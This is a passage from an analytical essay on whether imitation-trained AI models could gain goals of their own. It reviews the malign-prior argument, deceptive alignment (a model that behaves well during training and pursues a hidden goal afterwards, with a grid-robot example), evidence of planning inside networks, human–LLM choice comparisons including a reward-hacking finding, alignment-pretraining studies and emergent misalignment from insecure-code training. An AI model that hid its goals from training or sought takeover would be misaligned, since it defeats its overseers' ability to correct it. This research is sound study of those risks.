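6. The false prediction leads people to do something that serves the beings, such as building an AI that works for them.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) defends the first step by pointing out that very simple rules can produce rich worlds. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on.

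Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings only make the explanation longer. The beings can't know which data the predictor has, so they have to pick at random from some range of important worlds that could be manipulated. A shorter program could pick from the same range directly, without first simulating a universe where intelligent life emerges and decides to do this. Both explanations would need the same information to single out the doctor's charts from all other data. Cohen and Hutter add that if this argument were wrong, people should also conclude that a demon has been feeding them their experiences.

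Christiano and Cohen debated the argument at length in 2021, disagreeing mainly about how many bits to count for each hypothesis. Cohen roughly estimated 96 bits for the story about the beings and 30 bits for a program that looks for important data directly. That gap of 66 bits would make the direct program about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times as plausible. The largest item, at 40 bits, was for the beings correctly guessing where a program would read its output from their universe. Cohen lowered it to 25 during the debate, which would still leave a factor of about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

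Christiano thought the comparison came out the other way by a huge margin. A hard drive on Earth is in an arbitrary place, so a program needs many bits to locate it. An advanced civilization could study its own physics and write its message wherever a short program would be most likely to read from, for example in the most energetic events in its universe. It could also use many such places at once. He was less sure that any civilization would want to do this.

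Another objection, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program couldn't use it themselves or simulate somebody who does. They would have to work with approximations. Cole Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he had long been skeptical for a reason close to Cohen and Hutter's last point. If good reasoning supports the idea that somebody is simulating us, then a predictor isn't being attacked when it believes this, and we should believe it too. He later partly changed his mind.

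I don't think either side has won the argument about the idealized predictor, since their estimates differ by dozens of bits and nobody can check them. The dispute matters much less for the doctor's copy. A real network can't simulate the history of another universe in the time it takes to predict a word, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building. Even in the ideal case, the predictor gives beings who cheat on small matters less weight after every false prediction, so the argument is worrying mainly where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic.

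### Borrowed planning and borrowed stories

The next three arguments start from the fact that people make plans and tell stories, and a good predictor of people has to handle both.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger expects a good copy of human decisions to contain a planning process, and worries that the copy could miss a limit on human planning. A person might plan only a few years ahead, while the copy learns to plan the same way but without that limit. Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim that "do X optimally" is simpler than "do X as a human would". They reply that even very thorough human work looks nothing like the behavior of a perfect optimizer that would take over the world to make sure of X, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice the difference.

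This answers their version better than Krueger's. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 10 points of health this year and nothing afterward, and another gives 3 points every year for decades. A doctor who looks three years ahead prefers the first, by 10 points to 9, and a planner with no horizon prefers the second. If the doctor chooses the first often enough in the records, they rule out the planner with no horizon. But records can only rule out a horizon that would have changed a decision she faced. Planners who look 50 and 500 years ahead might run a clinic in much the same way but do very different things with ten thousand copies of themselves. Krueger's claim was also more tentative than the restatement. He wrote that mistakes in the copied planning might be fairly harmless and that engineers might be able to rule out planning-like solutions altogether.

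In January 2023, Yudkowsky posted a shorter argument on Twitter that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the process doing this reasoning then discovers that controlling people is the best way to reach its ends, and so it takes control. The wording they quote from Yudkowsky doesn't include this second step.

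They reply that planning machinery must be given a goal, a set of actions and a model of what the actions do, and that it returns only a plan. Suppose the copy is predicting how the doctor would move a patient to another hospital. A routine somewhere in the network works out that she would phone the ward, book an ambulance and write a letter. The copy uses this plan to predict the next word of her notes and does not carry it out.

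If engineers connect the copy to a telephone, the call will go through. But the copy's plan is still a prediction of what the doctor would plan, for the doctor's reasons, so the risk is again that the prediction is poor. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that the parts of a dangerous planner would be available, but something else would have to give them a different goal.

A predictor could come to contain a process with its own goals by continuing a story about an AI that has them. In a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to treat its own recent actions as the beginning of a tale about a superintelligence, and then continues the tale. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter find it hard to see why a predictor would reach that conclusion unless someone deliberately set up the text that way, as happened with ChaosGPT, an agent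 that a user told to be destructive. Human authorship is the simpler explanation of text that people wrote. Even if a model continued such a story, it would be imitating an author who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the machine seized the power grid, but can't write the commands that would do it.

The point about authors is a good reason to doubt that a story could lead to a successful takeover by a pure imitator. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a story could lead to ordinary crime, because plenty of people know how to write a convincing fraudulent email, and a model playing a villain could send one. The goal would belong to the character, so it might disappear when the text changed.

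### Good behavior until training ends

The most influential of the six arguments is about deception. Hubinger and colleagues call it deceptive alignment, and in their account it needs an inner optimizer that meets three conditions. Applied to the doctor's copy, the argument runs:

1. Training produces a network that searches for ways to reach some goal other than matching the doctor.
2. The goal concerns what happens after the next change to the network's parameters, so the network has a reason to avoid changes that would replace the goal.
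3. The network can tell that training favors outputs like the doctor's, and that other outputs lead to such changes.
4. It expects the threat of change to end at some point.
5. It therefore writes what the doctor would write for as long as the threat lasts.
6. When it judges that the threat is gone, it pursues its own goal.

The paper illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Engineers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five runs, and the engineers can change the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change it so that it goes to A on the other four, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the last three, it reaches B three times and looks perfectly obedient during training.

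Cohen and Hutter first object that the examples in the paper come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions can have consequences over many steps. Hubinger has told them that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, including imitation. They reply that someone then has to show how it applies to imitation, and their own attempt to do so fails in two places.

To have a goal that extends past the next parameter change, a process inside an imitator would have to model itself as something that lasts. It would also have to regard the network after that change as itself, or at least care what that network does. But the process exists only because it helped predict the demonstrator's next action. Nothing after the prediction matters for that purpose, so the process has no need to model itself as lasting. No observation could show it that the later network is itself, and believing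 this wouldn't improve its predictions.

The other question is whether a deceptive process could protect itself. Such a network would need one part that predicts what the doctor would do and another that decides whether to output that prediction. Throughout training, the second part always decides to output it, so a constant could replace that part, and its parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting the doctor's exceptions. Training should therefore gradually remove the second part. Cohen and Hutter argue that even a superintelligent process couldn't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to output the prediction, which gives it almost no control over how thousands of parameters change. They admit that the argument depends on the design of the network and is not conclusive.

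Hubinger and colleagues had considered something similar. They thought that once a network became fully deceptive, its hidden goal would hardly affect its outputs, so training would leave the goal mostly fixed. They allowed for exceptions such as random drift and penalties on complexity, which could be important. If training shrinks every parameter by 0.01 percent at each step, as some training methods do, and nothing counteracts this, a parameter falls below 1 percent of its original size after 50,000 steps. But parameters that the doctor-predicting part also uses would not shrink like this. Cohen and Hutter think that a part doing two jobs would slowly lose the one that training doesn't reward, just as a network trained on both pictures and music gets worse at music if training continues on pictures alone.

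Hubinger and colleagues also note that deception takes extra computation, since the network has to keep looking for a chance to defect. This favors an honest copy. But they add that a deceptive network might be simpler, because it needn't store a complete account of the training objective if it can work that out from its input.

Knowledge of training is no longer much of an obstacle, because language models are trained on many descriptions of how companies train and release such models. Hubinger and colleagues expected systems to learn about their situation in this way. The case for a lasting goal is weaker. They thought such a goal most likely to arise where training rewards planning across episodes, and training to predict the doctor's next chart entry doesn't reward this. So for pure imitation, Cohen and Hutter seem to me to have the stronger argument, mostly because of their first objection.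 What happens when engineers continue with reinforcement learning on long tasks remains open.

Engineers could also limit the damage without knowing whether an inner optimizer exists. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the cautious imitator, which asks its demonstrator for help, as a way to do this. Suppose that a treacherous model of the doctor has matched her on every chart and now gives a harmful order a probability of 0.99, while an honest model gives it 0.0001. The imitator uses the lower figure, so it almost never issues the order, and most of the time it asks her instead. The treacherous model can do harm only by disagreeing with the honest one, and that disagreement makes the imitator ask the doctor. As before, this works only if an honest model is on the list and the doctor has a good answer to give.

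### What researchers have found inside trained predictors

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered no examples of inner optimizers. They expected such optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought one would be hard to recognize without a precise definition of "optimizer" or better ways of looking inside networks. Researchers have since found several kinds of search and planning in systems trained to predict.

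In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models, that had learned to predict sequences generated by simple linear rules. They found evidence that the early layers grouped neighboring items into pairs and the later layers used those pairs to improve a rule for getting from one item to the next. The later layers did this in a way that resembled gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces the error.

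Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, and suppose that the rule multiplies each number by some $w$. The pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting from $w = 0$, each step adds a tenth of the sum of every pair's error times its first number:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\left[\,1\,(2 - w) + 2\,(4 - 2w)\right]$$

The first three steps give $w = 1$, $1.5$ and $1.75$, so the prediction for the next number rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching 8.

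A network that does this is an inner optimizer by Hubinger's definition, since it searches for a value that scores well on an objective represented inside it. It is harmless because its objective is only to fit the numbers in the current input, and that objective doesn't persist to the next input. The finding proves that training on prediction can produce an optimizer, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the networks were tiny and the sequences artificial.

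A chess program is a closer parallel to Krueger's worry. Leela Chess Zero contains a network that learns partly by imitating the moves that a search program prefers. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network had learned through this training to do some planning of its own. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy.

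The best-known example in a language model involves rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended with "grab it". Before the model began the next line, internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the planned word affected the choice of the words before it.

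It makes sense that training on text would lead to this ability. Poets choose words in the middle of a line to set up the rhyme, so a model with a good guess about the rhyme will predict those words better. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, but the ability doesn't seem to require it.

### From a rhyme to a lasting goal

The plan to end on "rabbit" came from the poem, lasted for one line, and helped the model do what its training had rewarded. The goal in the argument about deception would instead have to be present whatever the model was reading, persist from one text to the next, and sometimes make the model choose an output that was worse by the standard of its training.

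A language model keeps no memory between texts unless somebody gives it one. A lasting goal must therefore be stored either in the parameters, so that the model applies it again each time, or in notes that a later run reads. Both are plausible. The doctor's concern for her patients would also have to be stored in the parameters to guide her copy from one chart to the next. Finding a lasting goal would not in itself be bad news, because a copy without one could not carry her values into a new situation.

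Researchers could look for such a goal by checking whether a model's predictions favor particular outcomes across unrelated texts. Anthropic's coin-toss test, in which tails meant a request for help with a poisoning, was a small check of this kind. The base model's nearly equal odds are mild evidence that it had no goal favoring either result, though a model hiding such a goal would also have given equal odds.

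Looking inside the network could help with that. For the rhyme, researchers knew roughly what the plan would be and could test it by changing one feature. To find a hidden goal in the copy of the doctor, they would have to recognize something no one had described in advance. They could start with the few decisions where the copy departs from her and check whether the same internal features caused them. If the departures had unrelated causes, they would probably just be mistakes. If they shared a cause, and changing it shifted the copy's choices in the same direction on very different charts, the copy would have something much closer to a goal of its own.

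## How language models' choices compare with those of human participants

Researchers can give people and language models the same task and compare their choices. Most such tasks set a goal and measure how well participants reach it, which reveals little about what goals they would choose for themselves. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game in which players choose their own goals.

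### Choosing which potion to brew

Each player takes the role of an apprentice alchemist. On every turn, she picks one of six potions and then selects two or four ingredients in order. If the order is right, the flask fills. The recipes never change, and she has to discover them by trial and error. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, she has 144 turns in which she can choose freely. Then she takes a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new potions whose recipes she could work out from the others.

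An earlier study had collected data from 175 people. They got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so they tried to learn them largely out of curiosity. Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran five language models through it 50 times each. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on human choices in psychology experiments. The table gives averages.

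| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on free turns | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct on surprise test (six known potions) | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion as last turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Entropy of potion choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

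Entropy measures how widely a player spread her choices. If $p_i$ is the share of free turns she spent on potion $i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a player's choices is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and about 1.79 if the player picks all six equally often. The human average of 1.67 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 5.3 potions, and GPT-5's average of 0.12 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.1.

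People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over. Its median score was 100 percent on the free turns and 17 percent on the test, about what a player would get by knowing one recipe in six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. The term seems a little harsh, since the model wasn't told to learn every recipe, although people mostly learned them without being rewarded for it either.

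Claude's favorite in every run was the first potion on the list, which it mostly failed to brew. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude's success rate on free turns rose from 7 to 45 percent. Some of the gap between models and people therefore reflects how a model handles a particular wording, and is weak evidence of the model's goals.

Gemini behaved most like people. It repeated potions about as often as they did and had a similar preference for easy ones. But its test scores were nearly perfect in almost every run, while people's varied widely. When all the measures were combined, every model's runs were farther from the nearest person than people were from each other.

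These differences mostly remained when the set-up changed. Asking models to reason step by step raised their scores, but it cut Gemini's rate of repetition to 30 percent, well below the human rate. Telling models that they were university students earning course credit had little effect. When GPT-5.4 played on a web page like the one people had used, it tended to repeat potions whether or not it had succeeded with them.

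The game is only mildly unfamiliar, since puzzles about combining ingredients are common in research and fiction. A system that had learned human curiosity should have shown it here. But all four general-purpose models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from these results whether they never learned curiosity from imitation or lost it in later training. Newer models may also behave differently.

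Molinaro and colleagues also used a fishing game, in which players fill a net with one kind of animal and lose their progress if they switch to another. People tend to stick with their choice even when switching would be better. On a scale where 0 means switching at the best moment and higher numbers mean persisting too long, people averaged 3.17 and Qwen 2.67, which were not significantly different. Yet Qwen filled about 34 nets to people's 39, partly because it more often picked a poor alternative when it switched. The researchers think Qwen's apparent bias toward persisting came from playing poorly overall. Gemini resembled people on all three measures in this game, but the human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

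### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is a more direct test of imitation, because Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the responses of people in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, which contains written transcripts from 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. They used behavior cloning with the usual logarithmic loss, calculated only on the words that record a person's response.

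The researchers then compared Centaur with Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They tested the models first on people whose data Centaur had not seen, then on tasks that differed from its training tasks in various ways. The table shows the loss in each test (lower is better).

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
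| Psych-101 experiments | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic-carpet game | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm" | Three options to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law-school exam | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what the person actually did, compared with 56 percent for Llama. Its advantage did not shrink as the tasks became less familiar, which is an encouraging sign that imitation carries over to new situations. But losses aren't strictly comparable across tasks. On the logic questions, the typical probability was only slightly higher for Centaur, at about 19 percent compared with 15 percent for Llama.

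Two of the tasks also resembled ones in Centaur's training data. It had trained on a version of the magic-carpet game with spaceships instead of carpets, and on games like Maggie's farm with two options or more than three, though none with exactly three. The exam questions were a bigger step, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of task outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

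### Predicting a choice and making one

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted only a participant's next choice, given everything she had done so far. That can make a poor imitation look good. Suppose a woman plays two slot machines for 100 turns. One pays more often for the first 50 turns, and the other pays more often after that. She notices and switches once, on turn 56. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

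Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore tested Centaur both on predicting choices and on playing by itself. In a game much like this one, Centaur predicted better than Llama but adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program, not from people, so the prediction result is weaker evidence about human behavior.

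The other two tasks used human data. In the "horizon" task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices fairly well, but it did not show this pattern when it played the task itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was new to Centaur, players must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones.

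Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reported that it resembled people. It scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for human participants, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams measured different features of play, which may explain why their findings disagree, since a player can reach a typical score while making choices in an unusual order.

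Centaur's results in the alchemy game support the critics. It changed potions more often than people did, learned few recipes, and often gave answers that weren't among the options, so the researchers had to ask again. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices but had to make its own in the game, and the model that imitates the doctor would likewise have to go from predicting charts to writing them.

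Another criticism is that Centaur may rely on patterns in people's choices rather than on the task instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat those models on two. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu similarly find that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

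Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur mostly kept predicting the participants' actual answers, and Liu and Ding take this as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. That inference is weak, because the rest of the transcript showed participants giving other answers, which was good reason to predict that they wouldn't follow the order. The test that deleted the instructions provides better evidence, but it shows only that Centaur can predict answers without understanding the task. Its predictions were significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

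*Not Even Wrong* (2025) draws the broadest conclusion, that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behavior shows that a model shares the mechanisms that produce it. Whether it shares them may not matter for ordinary predictions, but it would matter for the doctor's copy once it had to act in situations her records don't cover.

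### Honesty and kindness

One way to learn more about what causes an AI's choices is to fit a model of human motives to them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, did this for polite speech. In one of their stories, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert thinks it deserves one star out of five. What would she say if she could choose only among "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations?

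The simplest version of the model has a speaker who balances informing the listener against making her feel good. If $s$ is the true rating and $u$ is the remark, its value to the speaker is

$$U(u) = \phi \log P(s \mid u) + (1 - \phi)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{stars} \mid u]$$

Here $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a literal-minded listener assigns to the true rating after hearing the remark, and the last term is the number of stars the listener would expect. A speaker with $\phi = 1$ cares only about informing, and one with $\phi = 0$ only about kindness.

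Suppose "terrible" makes the listener 80 percent sure of one star, with an expected rating of 1.2. "Not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely, so the figures are 25 percent and 2.5. "Amazing" gives 1 percent and 4.8. The values for three speakers are then:

| Remark | $\phi = 0.9$ | $\phi = 0.5$ | $\phi = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.00 | 0.56 | 1.72 |
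| "Amazing" | −3.66 | 0.10 | 2.92 |

The blunt speaker says "terrible", the balanced one says "not amazing", and the one who cares mostly about being kind tells a lie. The full model adds a speaker who also cares how she comes across. In that model, $\phi$ is the balance between bluntness and kindness that she wants the listener to see in her.

In the original human study, the fitted value of $\phi$ was 0.49 for people who tried to be informative, 0.37 for those who tried to be kind, and 0.36 for those who tried to be both. The last group often gave indirect answers, such as "not amazing" to describe something bad.

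Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In models that reasoned before answering, $\phi$ was about 0.2 higher than in those that didn't, so they leaned further toward informing. Increasing the amount of reasoning made no significant difference. But the models that reasoned were also different releases from the ones that didn't (OpenAI's o4-mini against ChatGPT-4o, for instance), so something else about their training could explain the gap.

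The researchers also trained two small open models further on preference data, using two datasets and two training methods with each, and tracked how the fitted values changed. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of that training. After training, the fitted values still seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the data or method. Both starting models had already been through some post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the earlier post-training.

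The comparison with people is rough because the people were told which goal to pursue and the models weren't, and because Murthy and colleagues changed the rating scale from hearts to stars. The fitted weights are still more informative than a simple match in answers, since they can be used to predict what a speaker would say in an untested case. They would describe a doctor's choices about how to break bad news better than her choices about things that involve no listener.

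### Base models and assistants

Comparing base models with post-trained versions of the same models is a better test of what imitation alone supplies. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, an enlarged collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. They tested several sizes of three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) on participants whose data had been held back for testing. As with Centaur, they scored each model by the probability it gave to each person's actual response.

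The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. If the losses followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the reasoning model exceeded one from its base model about 54 percent of the time.

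However, the gap for instruction-following Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. More post-training is a plausible reason, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

Binz and colleagues found that a model's top choice matched people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation. If post-training only made the model more certain of its answers while people remained erratic, its top choice would stay the same and would match people's choices as often as before.

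The gap appeared in every kind of task and was largest in language and reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts and biases, which would make a model less human-like without making its values worse. If later training stopped the doctor's copy from converting pounds to kilograms by halving, the copy would predict her doses less well but treat her patients better. This change would raise the loss, just as a decline in honesty would.

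Language models may also depart from people by exaggerating human biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) titled their study *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Binz and colleagues cite it alongside work in which human-like biases faded in newer models. Both changes make a model less like people, but in moral dilemmas exaggerating a bias could be more dangerous than losing it. Psych-201 includes moral dilemmas, but an average over hundreds of experiments, most of them about other things, can't show how far moral choices have shifted.

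Further training can make models more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Centaur, whose extra training rewards it for matching people, predicted them better on tasks outside its training data, with an average $d$ of 0.28.

These results are moderately good evidence that pretraining supplies human-like patterns of choice and that the usual later training removes some of them. However, the models predicted each response from the participant's own history, a weakness that Namazova and colleagues also found in tests of Centaur. A base model might predict these responses well and still choose oddly when making its own decisions. Having ordinary base models play the alchemy game would help test this, though getting valid answers from them would take some care.

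Many of the experiments are well known, and some of their data may have been in the models' training text. A base model and the assistant built from it share that text, so such overlap can't easily explain the gap between them unless post-training weakens recall. It could explain some of the improvement in base models over time. Only experiments that change the training text can show directly which texts a pattern came from.

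### Whose choices the model should match

Binz and colleagues also tried to make models predict particular people better. Before each transcript, they added an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, and any available diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely helped, with effects ranging from a $d$ of −0.02 to 0.02, even in experiments where age was known to make a difference. A description of the doctor might therefore do little to turn a general model into a copy of her, although a long record of her decisions would give it far more information than her age and education.

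A model that matches people in general must also match how they differ. Molinaro and colleagues criticize the models because the models' runs were too much alike. This is a fault if scientists want to use the models as artificial participants, but whether it is a fault in AI doctors that need to be safe depends on what the runs have in common. If 5 percent of doctors would manipulate patients when they could get away with it, a perfect imitation of the whole profession would do so in 5 percent of its runs, or 500 of 10,000 copies. As Molinaro and colleagues point out, matching human goals is not always desirable.

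A comparison with human participants also can't include a situation that no person could be in, but researchers could approach such situations gradually. They could ask doctors to manage one simulated clinic, then a hundred, then ten thousand staffed by copies of themselves, and give models the same simulation. If the models' choices diverged from the doctors' as the number of clinics grew, that would be a warning, even though the doctors would know that no real patients were at stake.

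## Experiments that change the training text and test for changed values

Experiments can show which training texts gave a model a habit, which comparisons with people can't do. Researchers train two models the same way, except that they change part of the text one of them imitates. They then test both models in situations the changed text doesn't cover. If the models behave differently, the changed text is the likely cause.

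Engineers could test this by giving extra training to two copies of a model that imitates a doctor. One copy would train on pages about vets who are gentle with frightened animals, and the other on the same number of pages about hospital parking. The engineers would then ask both copies how to treat a rude, drunk patient. If the first copy gave kinder answers than the second, it would have learned something about treating people from reading about animals. The parking pages serve as a control, because almost any extra training changes a model's answers a little.

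### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an AI on writing about AI affects how it behaves. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly web text. One model got the ordinary text, and another got the same text with nearly everything about AI removed, which was about 9 percent of the documents. Others got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. These made up about 1 percent of the total and included mock news articles, textbook chapters and film plots.

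The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, so those questions are the better test of whether what the models learned carried over to other scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last two columns are for models that had been through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

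| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched | Assistant, matched | Assistant, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

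The good examples had a large effect, and much of it survived post-training. But the ordinary base model chose the bad option close to half the time, which is the rate guessing would produce, and its answers depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did. It may not have learned a clear prediction of what an AI would do, in which case the good examples supplied one and didn't replace a bad motive. When the bad examples came at the end of training, they did more than supply a missing prediction, since the model then chose the bad option 74 percent of the time, well above chance.

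Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. They did only one training run for each kind of text, so some of the more surprising differences could be due to chance.

The unmatched questions were new but not very unfamiliar. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, and they had the same two-option format. A model could do well on the unmatched ones by learning what sort of answer an AI in an AI-safety scenario is supposed to give.

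A side experiment comes closer to the case of someone with ordinary good habits who gains extraordinary power. The researchers trained a model on classic stories rewritten to include a kind, dependable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. This model did much worse on the high-stakes questions than the one trained on documents about high-stakes choices, so the decency in the stories carried over poorly to decisions about deception and power. Plot and scenery may have diluted the examples of decency too much, or the models may have been too small to generalize from them. The result is discouraging for the doctor's copy, because the doctor's records cover only ordinary decisions.

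### From animals to people

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a more hopeful result with far less text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,700 synthetic documents that connected concern for animals with good results and with being an AI assistant. One was a grant proposal to study whether scent diffusers calm cats in animal hospitals. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, but contained no instruction to care about animals.

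The control model instead trained on the same number of documents about urban density, a topic the researchers chose because it has similar political associations. After this training, the animal model showed more compassion toward people than the control model did, although none of its documents were about compassion for people. If the documents had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have had a probability of 0.007, or 0.009 after both models had some ordinary instruction training.

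The test of compassion for people had only 15 questions, and some were about other things. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. They acknowledge that the two sets of documents might have improved the model's general ability to answer questions by different amounts. The ordinary base model answered so poorly that almost any training raised its scores.

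Their larger test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about animals, including some about fictional species. Another language model grades the answers on up to 13 criteria, one of which is caution toward unfamiliar beings that might suffer. The animal model averaged 55.7 percent and the control 44.8 percent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that compassion spread to beings the documents never mentioned. But the animal model did slightly worse on questions about things that only look sentient, so it may have extended its concern a little too far.

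Before any further training, a model trained on documents scored 77 percent on ANIMA, and one trained on questions and compassionate answers about animals scored 40 percent. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, both scored about 52 percent, so the documents no longer had an advantage over the questions and answers. They still had an 11-point advantage over the urban-density control after a similar amount of unrelated training. Tice and colleagues found their effect more durable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think this may be because Tice's team added documents to base models, whereas they added their own to a model that was already an assistant.

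Documents that tied compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI. The model may have learned a general concern for others and applied it to people, or it may have learned that AI assistants are compassionate and then played the part of an AI assistant. Both explanations predict the same answers on these tests, but they would predict different answers if the model stopped treating itself as an assistant.

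### Insecure code and the character who writes it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also make a model much worse. They trained assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

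*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment's controls, which were its most revealing part. Training on secure code had no such effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code didn't have the effect either when the request gave an educational reason for it. A decent programmer would give a security teacher an example of a bug, so what insecure code suggests about the person who wrote it depends on why it was requested.

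This fits the persona selection model, on which each training example is evidence about what character the assistant is. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at one to a million. A malicious programmer secretly adds a security hole to half of her answers, and a decent one makes the same mistake in one answer out of a hundred. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After five of them, the odds are

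$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 50^5 \approx 312$$

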